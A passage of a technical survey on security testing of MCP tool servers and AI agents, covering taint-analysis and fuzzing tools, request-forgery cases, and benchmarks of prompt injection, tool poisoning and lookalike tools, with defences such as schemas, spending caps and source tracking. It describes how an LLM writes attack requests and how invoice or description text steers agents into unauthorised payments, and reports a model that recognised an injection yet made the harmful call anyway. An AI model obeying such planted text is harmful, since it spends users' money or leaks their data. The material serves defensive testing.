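Even so, the description is often the only information the model and the person approving a call have about the tool. Someone who approves a screenshot of a web page has not agreed to send the model a picture of a private file. A mismatch between the description and the tool's behavior is therefore worth reporting, even if the right fix is to rewrite the description.

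The objection doesn't apply to the 173 bugs ToFu found involving reflected output or log injection. The checks for these run whatever the tool's description says, so the bugs don't depend on reading a promise into it. They also do little to support Ananto and colleagues' broader claim that tools often fail to enforce what they document. The 74 cases of path traversal, request forgery and command injection are better evidence for that claim, because choosing the right check for them depends largely on the description.

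Descriptions therefore help testers choose tests, but settling a disputed result requires a rule from the tool's owner. For `save_receipt`, the rule might be that if the final path, after resolving all links, is outside the folder, the tool must return an error and write nothing. Two testers could then reach the same verdict without guessing what the developer meant.

### VIPER-MCP: from argument to dangerous operation

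Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VIPER-MCP*, start from the code instead of the description. They use taint analysis, which marks a tool's arguments as untrusted and follows them through the program. Their system covers path traversal, command injection and request forgery, and it also tests whether an agent can trigger the fault:

1. CodeQL, a tool for searching source code, looks for paths from an argument to a dangerous function with no recognised check on the way. The list has 93 such functions for JavaScript and TypeScript and 274 for Python.
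2. A second search identifies the tool that contains each path, so that the tester knows which one the agent has to call.
3. A language model writes four requests in different styles, each intended to make the agent call that tool with a harmful value.
4. An agent carries out the requests on a copy of the server with hooks on the dangerous functions.
5. If no request succeeds, a model scores the attempts, and the system revises a promising one and tries again.

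The scoring separates two problems:

F = S_tool + S_argument − penalties

Two scores run from 0 to 10: S_tool measures whether the agent chose the right tool, and S_argument measures how far the harmful value got. If a request scores 9 for the tool and 2 for the argument, the agent chose the right tool but the harmful value did not get through, so the next revision changes only the value. The penalties grow each time the system reuses a request, which encourages it to try others.

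Models often altered harmful values without being asked to, which made the attack fail. In one case the agent replaced the value with an ordinary project number, because that was what the address normally contained. In another it kept escaping the quotation marks that the attack needed. It passed the value on intact only after VIPER-MCP had reworded the request several times, and the eighth round produced an observable effect. A failed attempt is poor evidence that a tool is safe, because another model might pass the value on unchanged. ToFu avoids this problem by calling the tool directly, but its findings don't show that an agent would ever make the call.

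Sun, Kang and colleagues scanned 39,884 open-source repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities. They counted a case only if the agent called the intended tool, the harmful value reached the dangerous function and the researchers could observe an effect. They reported all 106 to the developers, and 67 had CVE numbers by publication. A CVE number gives a report some outside recognition, but it does not prove that the maintainer agreed with the report or fixed the fault.

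One confirmed fault was in bytebot, an agent that controls a computer. Its file-writing tool inserted the destination path into a system command without escaping it, and the command ran with full administrator rights inside a container. A caller could therefore run any command there by putting it in the argument meant for the file path.

In a comparison on 130 vulnerable servers and 130 without known faults of this kind, VIPER-MCP missed 7.7% of the vulnerable servers and wrongly flagged none of the others. A second scanner missed 63.8% and wrongly flagged 43.1%, and a third missed 73.1% and wrongly flagged 24.6%. But VIPER-MCP had already found 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers, so it was likely to find them again. Sun, Kang and colleagues attribute its ten misses to kinds of fault it doesn't cover, such as database injection. Those misses must then come from the 63 servers that other people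 had found, a miss rate of 16% for that group. With no false alarms on 130 servers, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the interval method used for the payment agent's timeouts.

The result depends heavily on which model fills the writing and scoring roles. The system triggered faults in 83 to 88 of the 130 vulnerable servers with GPT-5.4-mini, but in at most two with Claude Haiku 4.5, because that model refused to write the attacks.

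### ToolFuzz: runtime errors and wrong answers

A tool can also fail an honest user because its description is incomplete. *ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) looks for requests that lead to a runtime error or a wrong answer. It treats many of these failures as faults in the documentation, whereas ToFu checks the code against the documentation.

One example is a tool that searches PubMed, a database of medical papers. When a user asked for cancer papers from 2020, the agent put the year among the search words and received a paper from 2024. PubMed has a special syntax for dates, but the tool's description did not mention it. After Milev and colleagues added the syntax to the description, without changing the code, the agent wrote a correct query.

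Runtime errors are easy to recognise, but wrong answers need an oracle. ToolFuzz creates several versions of the same request, for example with "public libraries" in place of "libraries", and runs the agent on each. It flags the group only if three checks fail together:

- The agent does not pass the same arguments to the tool each time.
- The tool's outputs differ.
- The agent's answers don't match an expected answer, which a language model produces by answering the requests itself and taking a majority vote. A model rates the similarity from 1 to 10, with 5 as the threshold.

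Each check is unreliable alone. A weather tool may give different outputs for identical requests an hour apart, and an agent may make the same mistake every time. Requiring all three checks to fail reduces false alarms, but it also misses consistent mistakes, because they pass the first check.

Milev and colleagues tested 32 LangChain tools and 35 they had written themselves. When searching for wrong answers, ToolFuzz flagged 1,156 of 2,521 requests. A manual review confirmed 622 and rejected 534, so 46% of the reports were false. That is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim of a low false positive rate, although two simpler methods based on prompting a model did much worse, with 91% and 92% of their reports false.

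The 622 confirmed reports are requests, not separate faults, and many may have the same cause. For runtime errors, ToolFuzz found 999 requests that caused errors, but only 41 distinct errors. The two simpler methods found 38 and 42 distinct errors, though they needed about nine and six times as many requests.

ToolFuzz's reports can help improve tool descriptions. On a test of file operations, an agent with a terminal tool completed 21.5% of tasks with the original description, 25.4% after a model rewrote it without ToolFuzz's findings, and 30.4% after a model rewrote it with them. A little over half of the gain therefore came from the findings. The tests used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and newer models may cope better with incomplete descriptions.

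### The same 273 servers

Ananto and colleagues also ran other analysers on the servers they had tested with ToFu: VIPER-MCP, ToolFuzz, CodeQL's general security queries, a Cisco scanner that mainly examines descriptions, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 as a reviewer.

| Analyser | What counts as a finding | Servers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ToFu | A bug that the researchers reproduced | 118 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | The model's verdict on a tool | 119 |
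| CodeQL | A suspicious pattern in the code | 95 |
| ToolFuzz | A runtime error or a suspected wrong answer | 92 |
| VIPER-MCP, code search only | A path from an argument to a dangerous function | 48 |
| VIPER-MCP, confirmed | An attack that worked through an agent | 11 |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | A suspicious description, or one that doesn't match the code | 46 |

The table does not rank the analysers, because each row counts something different and only ToFu's results had been fully reviewed by hand. Together, the other analysers flagged 88 servers in which ToFu had no confirmed bug. Some of these reports are probably false alarms, but others may be real faults in code that ToFu never reached. About 63% of the servers that only the others flagged failed to start in ToFu's test environment, hung, or rejected every input before their main code ran.

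Four of VIPER-MCP's 11 confirmed attacks involved tools designed to run code or commands supplied by the caller. One ran AppleScript, a language for automating Macs, as its user would expect. Sun, Kang and colleagues exclude such tools from their definition of a vulnerability, so these four should not have counted. The comparison comes from the developers of a rival tool, but it suggests that VIPER-MCP's false alarm rate is above zero on other servers.

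### Request forgery in deployed servers

In server-side request forgery, a caller makes a server send a request to an address the caller chooses. The server may be able to reach internal systems that the caller cannot, such as a company's unprotected administration page. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that five organisations had fixed this fault in their MCP servers by October 2026. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, had reported the fault in all five cases.

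Google's case is the best documented. CVE-2026-14540 was a fault in MCP Toolbox for Databases, which connects agents to databases and other services. OSV's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026) lists versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 as affected and gives the fault a severity of 8.0 out of 10. The entry dates from 31 July, and its underlying record shows that Google assigned the CVE number itself.

The toolbox already cleaned the values that callers supplied, but its web client followed redirects without restriction and did not check the addresses it contacted. An attack could therefore work like this:

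1. The agent calls a tool with a crafted path on a service that the toolbox is allowed to use.
2. The toolbox sends its request to that service.
3. The service replies with a redirect to an internal address.
4. The toolbox follows the redirect and contacts the internal system.

The forbidden address doesn't have to appear in the argument, so a check on the argument can't catch it. According to Stanciuc, Google's fix adds lists of allowed and blocked address ranges. It also guards against DNS rebinding, in which a host name resolves to a harmless address when the server checks it and to an internal one when the server connects.

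At JPMorgan, the fault was in an open-source server for searching documentation. One tool checked web addresses against an approved list, but another fetched any address it received. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched the caller's address. The other three fixes were at the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Stanciuc cites a published advisory only for Google's fix. The details of JPMorgan's and Weaviate's fixes come from Mohiuddin.

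Mohiuddin had predicted in May that teams that shared no code would make this mistake, and the five cases fit his prediction. The cases do not show how common the mistake is, because he chose which servers to examine. Only seven of ToFu's 253 bugs were of this kind, but that sample left out many servers that depend on outside services, where request forgery may be more likely.

As published, neither ToFu nor VIPER-MCP could have tested Google's toolbox, because both support only Python and JavaScript or TypeScript, and NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* locates the fault in a file written in Go. A tester can still look for the fault from outside, whatever the language. In an isolated network, the tester sets up one web server that the tool may contact and another that stands in for an internal system. The first redirects every request to the second. If a request from the tool appears in the second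 server's log, the tool has followed a redirect that it should have refused, even if it returned an error.

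## Valid calls that serve the wrong purpose

A payment server without a single fault can still send money that its customer never meant to send. It might receive this call for either of two reasons:

```text
The customer asked for it:       create_payment(recipient="acct_991350", amount=50)
Text in an invoice prompted it:  create_payment(recipient="acct_991350", amount=50)
```

In one case, a customer owed a plumber 50 euros and told her agent to pay. In the other, she was disputing the bill and asked only for a summary of the invoice, but the invoice contained text telling the agent to pay at once, and the agent did. The agent's payment calls were identical in both cases, and so were the confirmations.

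### The limit of checking messages

If a wanted call and an unwanted call are identical messages, a check based only on the message must treat them the same way. It either blocks the payment that the customer requested or allows the one that she didn't. Randomizing the verdict does not help, because a check that accepts this message with probability q blocks the wanted payment with probability 1 − q and allows the unwanted one with probability q, so the two error rates always add up to 1.

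The argument applies to any checker that receives only the message, whether it is a JSON Schema, a hand-written validator or a language model. It covers only messages that can be right in one situation and wrong in another. A schema can stop a call for minus 40 euros because that call is wrong whoever caused it.

Adding the history of the exchange helps only if the two histories differ in something the check can read. In both cases, the payment server's history shows that the client fetched the list of tools, created a payment and confirmed it. A check in the agent framework can tell the two cases apart because the history there includes what the customer asked for.

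Even the full conversation may not show whether a call serves the user's purpose. Suppose a user writes "Pay this invoice", but somebody changed the account number before the invoice arrived. A genuine invoice with that account number would produce exactly the same conversation. To tell the two cases apart, the check needs a fact from outside the text, such as a valid signature from the supplier.

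*MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for building prompt injection tests, makes this dependence part of its definition of an attack. If a task relies on a document, text in that document counts as an injection only if it tries to bring about something the document's owner has no right to decide. A biller sets the amount of its own bill, so a changed amount there is ordinary data, but an unrelated email that causes the same change to the payment is an attack. The rule doesn't count overcharging by the biller as an attack, which is fair for a test of agents, since a human clerk couldn't detect it from the bill either.

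### Injections in tool results

A tester can get around the limit because she writes both the customer's request and the attack, so she knows in advance which action nobody authorised. A misuse test gives an agent a task, tools connected to data, and hostile text where the agent will read it. The tester then runs the whole agent and checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved.

AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, set the pattern for testing agents against hostile text in tool results. It contains 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, according to *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026). *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) reports that each run pairs a user task with an attacker's task in one of four simulated settings (banking, Slack, travel and office work), and that code written for each task then checks the final state of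 the simulation and the record of tool calls.

Testers report three rates (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026): how often the attacker's action happened, and how often the agent completed user tasks without an attack and under attack. Testers need the task rates because an agent that refuses all work resists every injection. For example, in *AutoDojo* (2026), AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded in less than 10% of cases against DeepSeek-V4-Pro with no defence. PIGuard, a filter that screens text for injections, reduced this to zero, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. AutoDojo's own attacks, which adapt to the agent under test, still succeeded in 8.2% of cases.

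A low rate may also mean that the attacker's aims are too easy to recognise. In one AgentDojo task, the user wants to schedule a recurring payment of 50.0. The benchmark's attack tries to make the agent change the user's password, which has nothing to do with the request. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, tried smaller changes, such as a payment of 51.0 or a date one day later. They kept only target calls that fitted the tool's schema and could run at that point in the task, so checks on syntax and order would pass them all.

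With three attempts per case, attacks aimed at such incorrect calls succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 32.4% of AgentDojo cases, while the benchmark's own attacks succeeded in 2.3%. For Claude Opus 5, the rates were 7.5% and 1.5%. On *AgentDyn* (2026), which follows AgentDojo's design but has more open-ended tasks, they were 16.5% and zero.

The two kinds of attack were scored differently, which may explain part of the gap. Gong and colleagues counted a small change as successful if the tool call matched, but scored the original attacks with the benchmark's check of the resulting state. In a separate set of text tasks, one judge model scored both kinds, and the attack success rate for GPT-5.6 Sol still rose from 0.4% to 33.0%. Most of the effect is probably real, so a payment agent's tests should include attacks that alter a payment the customer did request.

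### Hostile tool descriptions

In tool poisoning, an attacker puts instructions in a tool's description. The attack can work even if the agent never calls the poisoned tool, because the model reads every description. For example, the description of a currency converter might contain a false rule about where `create_payment` must send money.

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) collected 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers, added poisoned tools and gave models ordinary requests. An attack succeeded if the model called one of the legitimate tools to do what the attacker wanted. The average success rate across 20 model settings was 36.5%, with a range from 5.1% for Qwen3-14b with reasoning turned off to 72.8% for o1-mini. Attacks that altered an argument of a requested call succeeded most often, in 46.7% of cases.

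The researchers used the call that the model wrote as the oracle, without executing it or measuring whether the agent completed the user's task. They also counted an attack as failed when the model called the poisoned tool itself, which happened in 18.9% of the failures. The model had followed the hostile text in those cases too, so the success rate understates how often the text influenced it.

Wang, Gao and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often more vulnerable, but newer models do not fit that pattern well. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested 18 models with 12 frameworks and 45 attack scenarios. Attack success rates ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. The attacks differed from those in MCPTox, so we cannot tell from the two studies how much models have improved.

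Shaikh and Montaruli executed the calls and recorded how far each attack got. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the scored runs. In 64.9% of these successes, the evidence was that the agent had issued the attacker's call. In another 23.0%, it had contacted the attacker's server, and in the remaining 12.1%, a planted secret had arrived there. The success rate is therefore 22.9%, 8.0% or 2.8%, depending on whether the tester requires a call, a connection or a stolen secret.

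The model's comments are poor evidence of whether it resisted an attack. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified the description as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway, so an oracle that checked only its comments would have recorded these cases as successful defences.

No framework in the study had a deliberate defence against poisoned descriptions, and in nine of them attacks succeeded 23% to 26% of the time. A scanner that searched descriptions for suspicious patterns rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios, but also nine of 125 harmless descriptions (7.2%). Such a scanner checks syntax, and an attacker can often word the same instruction differently.

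### Tools with similar names

An agent may also send a valid call to the wrong tool. Suppose it has access to the customer's payment server and to an unknown server that also offers `create_payment`. The arguments may be correct whichever server the agent calls. A tester can ask the agent to make a payment and check which server receives the call.

In *MCPSecBench*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied 17 types of attack, including imitation of tool names and of server names. They tested Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's platform with GPT-4.1, and the code editor Cursor, running each applicable attack 15 times. Both kinds of imitation and poisoned descriptions succeeded in every run on all three, while hostile text in tool results succeeded in 33.3%, 0% and 26.7% of runs, respectively.

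The 0% is not evidence that OpenAI's platform resisted the attack. Yang, Gao and colleagues counted a run as a success if it violated their definition of secure behaviour, as a refusal if the system detected and declined the attack, and as an execution error if it failed for an unrelated technical reason. OpenAI's platform had no successes or refusals for this attack, so every run was an execution error. The benchmark does not measure task success, so it cannot show whether a defence makes the agent less useful.

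It also includes attacks on the network connection, all of which succeeded on every platform. These attacks don't measure the model's judgement. To address this, *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) keeps the surrounding software fixed and changes only the model. Average attack success ranged from 44.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 81.6% for Grok 4.3, but one attack that redirected the connection worked against every model, because nothing in the text the models read revealed it.

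Simple checks can prevent some confusion between tools. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, found that four popular applications ran the model's calls without independently verifying the tool's identity or arguments. The applications also tried to call tools that no longer existed but still appeared in the conversation. Checking the name against the current list of tools would catch this. Pydantic AI, one of the frameworks in Shaikh and Montaruli's study, rejects duplicate tool names, and attacks succeeded against it only 16.6% of the time. Rejecting duplicates stops an exact copy of `create_payment`, but not a tool called `create_payments`.

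### Chains of permitted calls

Several calls can do harm together even if the customer allows each one. Ten payments of 480 euros stay within the payment tool's 500-euro limit per payment, but they add up to 4,800 euros. If a customer lets her agent read bank statements and send email, it can email her statement to a stranger without either tool exceeding its permissions.

To test for this, the tester needs a rule about the whole sequence of calls, such as a maximum daily total or a ban on sending statements outside the company. She can check the ban by planting a unique string in a statement and searching all outgoing messages for it, much as Shaikh and Montaruli checked whether their planted secret had arrived.

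The search misses statements the agent has paraphrased. Wang, Xiang and colleagues therefore use exact checks on tool calls where they can and a language model as judge where success depends on meaning. The choice of scoring method affects the results. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of hostile text in tool results and other material, a judge model counted 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised, while a rule-based check counted 15.4%. Birhan and colleagues also got different rates when they scored the same six attacks both ways.

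### Adaptive attacks and the price of defence

MetaPI is the most demanding of these 2026 benchmarks for testing defences, because it adapts each attack to the agent and measures how much useful work the agent can still do. It adds attacks to three existing benchmarks of personal-assistant, customer-service and command-line tasks. An attacking model revises the hostile text up to 12 times based on the agent's responses, and the final set has 183 attacks. An attack counts as successful if the agent requests the harmful call with the required arguments, even if the call then fails.

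These are the results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the personal-assistant tasks:

| Defence | Attack success | Task success without an attack | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 82.5% | 1.00× |
| Spotlighting, which marks outside text as untrusted | 25.0% | 80.4% | 1.09× |
| DRIFT, which applies rules and isolates injections | 22.9% | 70.5% | 1.82× |
| CaMeL, which restricts where untrusted data can flow | 0.0% | 33.7% | 2.31× |

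No attacks succeeded against CaMeL, partly because the toolkit had trouble delivering some of them. CaMeL also prevented more than half of the work that the undefended agent could do. Without a defence, GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi K3 and Claude Sonnet 5 resisted attacks better than DeepSeek's model, but more than 20% of attacks still succeeded against each of them.

Task success alone would be a misleading measure of safety. In *INFUSE*, GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, but it often also carried out the attacker's instructions. For example, checking only that a plumber had been paid would not reveal a second payment to somebody else.

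### Protocol tests and misuse tests

Both kinds of test may end with the same `create_payment` message, but they differ in nearly everything else:

| | Protocol test | Misuse test |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A message or a short sequence, often invalid | A user's request, with hostile text in a result or a tool description |
| Unit tested | A parser, SDK, client or server | The whole agent, including the model, the framework, the tools and their data |
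| Oracle | A schema, an error code, a written rule or the payment records | Whether an action known to be unauthorised took place, and whether the agent completed the user's task |
| Repeatability | High, if the tester resets the server | Lower, because results vary with the run, the model and the wording |
| Cost | Almost nothing per message | At least one full agent run per attempt |
| Meaning of a pass | The software handled these inputs correctly | The agent resisted these attacks in these runs |

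The wording of an attack can matter more than its aim. *ToolHazard* (2026) placed its attacks in six kinds of surrounding text and used code to check the final state of the system. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 1.18% of the time with one kind and 59.14% with another, although the model did the legitimate work about equally well in both. A tester who had tried only the weakest wording would have reported that the agent was very safe. Misuse tests therefore need several wordings as well as repeated trials.

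This makes misuse tests expensive. Yang, Gao and colleagues paid between $0.11 and $0.41 per round of testing on undefended platforms, which is affordable for 15 runs. MetaPI's 183 attacks, with up to 12 revisions each, can require 2,196 attempts for one combination of model and defence. The tester also has to repeat misuse tests after changing the model, the framework or the list of tools, because the tests cover all three. The server's protocol tests do not need repeating when only the model changes.

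### Turning policy into schema

The limit applies to messages that can be either wanted or unwanted, so a tool's owner can reduce misuse by allowing fewer such messages. This argument comes from language-theoretic security, which Len Sassaman, Meredith Patterson, Sergey Bratus and others developed in the early 2010s. They treat a program's valid inputs as a formal language. The program should check the whole input against the definition of that language before acting on any part of it, and the language should be simple enough that the check always gives a definite answer. Their main concern was crafted input that makes a program behave in ways its author never intended. For a payment tool, the same reasoning also raises the question of how small the language can be while still letting customers pay their bills.

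At present it is very large. `create_payment` accepts a million account numbers and, counting only whole cents, 50,000 amounts, which makes 50 billion possible calls. Suppose this customer has only two regular suppliers. The server could publish a narrower schema for her:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "recipient": { "enum": ["acct_204718", "acct_310552"] },
    "amount_cents": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 50000 }
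  },
  "required": ["recipient", "amount_cents"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

This leaves 100,000 possible calls. A payment to `acct_991350` now violates the schema, so an ordinary validator can reject it without information about why the agent made the call. The owner could go further and replace both fields with an `invoice_id`. If the customer has approved 12 invoices, only 12 calls are possible, and the model no longer chooses a recipient or an amount.

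The approved list helps only if the agent cannot change it. If another tool lets the agent add suppliers, the attacker can get around the list with just one extra call. The customer should therefore edit the list herself, through a page that the agent cannot use.

A spending cap covers sequences of payments. Let T be the total that the customer has already paid today and a the new amount. With a daily cap of 600 euros, the server accepts the payment only if:

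T + a ≤ 600

Only the first of the ten 480-euro payments now succeeds, because a second would bring the day's total to 960 euros, above the 600-euro limit. The customer can lose no more than 600 euros a day, whatever persuaded the agent to pay. As with overlapping confirmations, the server has to check and update the total in a single operation.

Records of where values came from can separate the two payments at the start of this section. The agent framework might keep this record beside a call:

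```json
{
  "recipient": { "value": "acct_204718", "source": "approved_list" },
  "amount_cents": { "value": 5100, "source": "email_882" }
}
```

One possible rule would require the recipient to come from the customer or her approved list, and the amount to come from the customer or the recipient's own invoice. The framework would reject this call because the amount came from an email. The framework should also record what prompted the call itself, so that it can reject a payment when the customer asked only for a summary. Ordinary code can then distinguish the two histories by reading a field.

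Software has to write these records, because if the model fills in the `source` field, hostile text can tell it to write "customer". Tracking sources is also difficult once a model has read trusted and untrusted text together, because either may have influenced what it writes next. According to Gong and colleagues, CaMeL addresses this by preventing untrusted data from influencing which steps to take, and another system, Progent, checks each tool call against written rules about what the agent may do.

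### What still gets through

The table shows what each control does with five cases. The source rule is the one for recipients and amounts given above.

| Case | Approved list | Daily cap | Source rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invoice makes the agent pay a stranger 50 euros | Blocks | Allows | Blocks |
| A web page makes the agent pay an approved supplier 480 euros ten times | Allows | Blocks nine | Blocks all |
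| An email makes the agent pay an approved supplier 51 euros instead of 50 | Allows | Allows | Blocks |
| An approved supplier's own invoice overcharges by one euro | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| The customer wants to pay a new supplier 50 euros | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

All three controls allow the overcharged invoice. The customer could close this gap by recording the price she agreed to and having the server compare it with the amount. An attacker would then try to change the recorded price, so the customer would have to protect that record the same way as the approved list.

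In the last case, the approved list blocks a payment that the customer wants. She can add the supplier and try again, but if this happens often, she may approve additions without reading them or stop using the agent. Strict rules also stop legitimate actions that nobody anticipated, which may explain some of the work that CaMeL prevented in MetaPI's tests.

Free-text fields leave another gap. If the tool had a `note` field for a message to the supplier, the agent could put the customer's bank balance in it, and the call would fit any schema that allows ordinary sentences. The owner could restrict notes to an invoice number, but then the field couldn't be used for anything else.

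The controls are weakest when the customer leaves decisions to the agent. If she writes "Pay whatever is due this week", she names neither a recipient nor an amount, so the framework has little to compare a call with. *AutoDojo* grouped AgentDojo's banking tasks by how much the user left open. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence, attacks succeeded in 66.7% of cases in the most open group, 23.2% in the middle group and 13.9% when the user had specified everything. More precise requests therefore help, but the customer then has to make more of the decisions she wanted to leave to the agent.

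## Which faults occur in practice and what a clean test run shows

Developers rarely have time for every test, so it helps to know which faults trouble the people who run tool servers. Two research groups read bug reports from public MCP server projects on GitHub and sorted the faults into taxonomies. Broken protocol messages were not the main problem in either collection.

### Two collections of bug reports

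Taraghi and colleagues searched for repositories that use the official Python SDK and found 13,555. After they removed unpopular and unsuitable projects, 279 remained, with 8,304 closed issues in English. They used a language model to pick out the bug reports and a clustering program to group them by topic, then selected those about MCP. Two researchers labelled 407 issues by hand. They set aside 24 that they could not verify or explain and gave some of the others more than one label, which made 419 labels in total.

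| Where the fault lies | Labels | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the server and its tools | 133 | 31.7% | A tool's code expects different arguments from those in its schema |
| Between the server and the host application | 120 | 28.6% | The host looks for the server's program in the wrong place |
| The server's installation and surroundings | 115 | 27.4% | A required library is missing |
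| Documentation | 29 | 6.9% | The setup instructions are out of date |
| General programming | 22 | 5.3% | A typing error crashes the server |

Owotogbe and colleagues started from two public lists of MCP servers, so their collection is not limited to Python. They kept 473 actively maintained repositories and chose the 200 with the most fault reports. Keyword filters left 2,016 discussions, and the researchers confirmed 833 of them as faults that affect a running server. The largest of the 11 fault categories are tools (192 faults, 23.0%), data and schemas (147, 17.6%), and state and configuration (143, 17.2%).

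Many of the data faults are in what the server returns. One server for Jupyter notebooks returned source code as a list of single characters, inside a valid JSON-RPC message. Another returned an empty result for any address containing an underscore, even when matching content existed. Neither fault causes a crash or an error message.

The percentages in the two studies are not comparable. Owotogbe and colleagues discarded 489 discussions of build and environment errors, while Taraghi and colleagues kept such faults, which make up most of their installation category.

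In Taraghi and colleagues' survey, two thirds of the practitioners who answered the relevant question had encountered faults in handling a tool's response, although this type accounts for only 18 of the 419 labels. In Owotogbe and colleagues' survey of 55 developers, 73% had encountered faults in tool execution. According to the abstract, respondents had experienced an average of 20 of the 27 subcategories, but the percentages in the results imply about 12. The 20 is probably out of the 45 items on the original questionnaire, which the researchers later merged into 27.

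### What malformed and out-of-sequence calls could reach

Taraghi and colleagues give a count for every subcategory, which allows a rough estimate of how many of these faults each kind of test could have found. The estimate below counts every fault in a subcategory as findable by a test if the subcategory's definition describes something the test is designed to trigger. It does not involve a fresh reading of the issues.

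| Test | Subcategories it could reach | Labels | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed calls | Parameter schemas and types (14), argument parsing (7), error reporting (3) | 24 | 5.7% |
| Out-of-sequence or overlapping calls | Host connection timing (16), access to shared files and data (5), sessions (3), concurrency in tools (2), tool connection timing (1) | 27 | 6.4% |
| Valid calls, with checks on the reply and its effects | Tool registration and discovery (19), outside services and client settings (17), logging (16), reply format (7), reply size (7), performance (6), execution logic (5), file paths (5), database queries (3) | 85 | 20.3% |
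| None of these | Installation, host settings, credentials, documentation, model errors and the rest | 283 | 67.5% |

Malformed and out-of-sequence calls together cover 51 labels, or 12%. If they also caught all 13 transport or message-format mismatches between host and server and all 22 general programming faults, the total would rise to 86 labels, or 21%. The total would be lower if some of the timing faults depend on a slow computer rather than on the order of messages.

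The percentage also depends on which labels are counted. Nobody would expect a test message to find a missing library or an outdated manual. Without the 86 labels for the server's environment and deployment and the 29 for documentation, the same 51 labels make up 17% of the remainder.

A developer with one afternoon for testing should therefore start the server the way the host does, make a valid call to each tool and check the results. Taraghi and colleagues give similar advice, because many faults come from paths, settings and variables that the host supplies. A test that starts the server directly would miss them.

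The choice of tests can depend on how severe a fault is as well as how often it occurs. Of the developers in Owotogbe and colleagues' survey who had met state-transition faults, 77% rated them major or critical, the highest proportion for any subcategory. State-transition faults include requests that arrive before the session is ready, but also ordinary mistakes in asynchronous code.

### Faults that nobody reports

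Fault reports over-represent the faults that users notice. A user whose server won't start notices immediately and may file a report. If the payment server silently books minus 40 euros, the error may go unnoticed until someone checks the accounts. Faults that only malformed calls trigger also produce few reports, because ordinary clients seldom send such calls.

People often report security faults privately, and those reports show a different mix of faults. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 119 CVE records and confirmed 24 as MCP vulnerabilities. Most were command injection, path traversal or remote code execution. By contrast, Taraghi and colleagues' subcategory for unsafe handling of input has a single label. CVE records are also biased, because researchers look for well-known kinds of weakness and are more likely to request a CVE number for a serious one.

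The studies' selection rules add to the problem. Both used closed issues from fairly popular projects, and Owotogbe and colleagues chose projects with many reported faults to find a wide variety. They warn that their counts do not estimate how common each fault is across MCP servers. The 12% above likewise estimates only how many of these reported faults the tests could have caught, and the share among unreported faults could be much higher.

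### A test of 414 public servers

Testing servers directly avoids relying on bug reports. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) describes such a test of MCP servers on the public internet, carried out in July 2026. The earlier probe was much narrower, testing 32 public servers with malformed addresses.

Padilla found candidates through 11 sources, including certificate logs, package registries, MCP directories and internet-wide scanning services. He then sent each address an `initialize` request. For an older transport, he opened an event stream first. For the current transport, he counted an address as an MCP server if it returned an HTTP success code and a valid result with a protocol version and capabilities. Four runs confirmed 640 distinct servers. His testing tool, Corvus, fully tested 414 of them. The others had gone offline, refused its probes or returned replies it could not use.

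One Corvus module sends malformed JSON-RPC, such as messages with a wrong version string, no `id` or an unknown method. Others put shell characters, database commands, file paths or internal network addresses into tool arguments. Another lists the tools twice, either 30 seconds apart or before and after a tool call, and reports a finding if a definition has changed without notice.

Corvus gives each finding a confidence score from 0 to 100. Findings of 40 or more appear in its output, and Padilla reviewed those of 70 or more by hand. These are some of the results:

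| Finding | Servers | Share of 414 |
|---|---|---|
| No OAuth, a standard method of authorising access | 380 | 91.8% |
| Poor handling of malformed messages | 52 | 12.6% |
| Signs of tool poisoning | 47 | 11.4% |
| Command or database injection | 38 | 9.2% |
| Schema checks bypassed | 31 | 7.5% |
| Server-side request forgery | 29 | 7.0% |

Padilla adds the rows for malformed messages and bypassed schemas to get 83 servers, but a server can appear in both. The true number is between 52 and 83, or 13% to 20% of those tested. It is also unclear what the 52 servers did wrong. Padilla's method counts replies that expose internal details, such as a stack trace, but the discussion of the results describes servers that accept malformed messages without an error. These are different faults, since a server can reveal a file path while correctly refusing a call.

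The 91.8% figure is the share of servers without OAuth, which includes servers protected by an API key or a fixed token. In the one run with a count of open servers, 106 of 464 confirmed servers (23%) let callers use tools without any credentials. Padilla also excluded servers that answered the first probe with an authentication error, which raises the 91.8% figure.

### How Padilla checked for false positives

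For serious findings, Padilla built a separate demonstration and ran it against the live server. Sixty-eight vulnerabilities passed his review and became security advisories, 19 of which were public when he wrote. Excluding authentication, the nine rows of his full results table add up to 275 entries. Many of these findings were therefore not confirmed to the same level as the 68, but they are not necessarily false positives, since a minor finding may be real without deserving an advisory.

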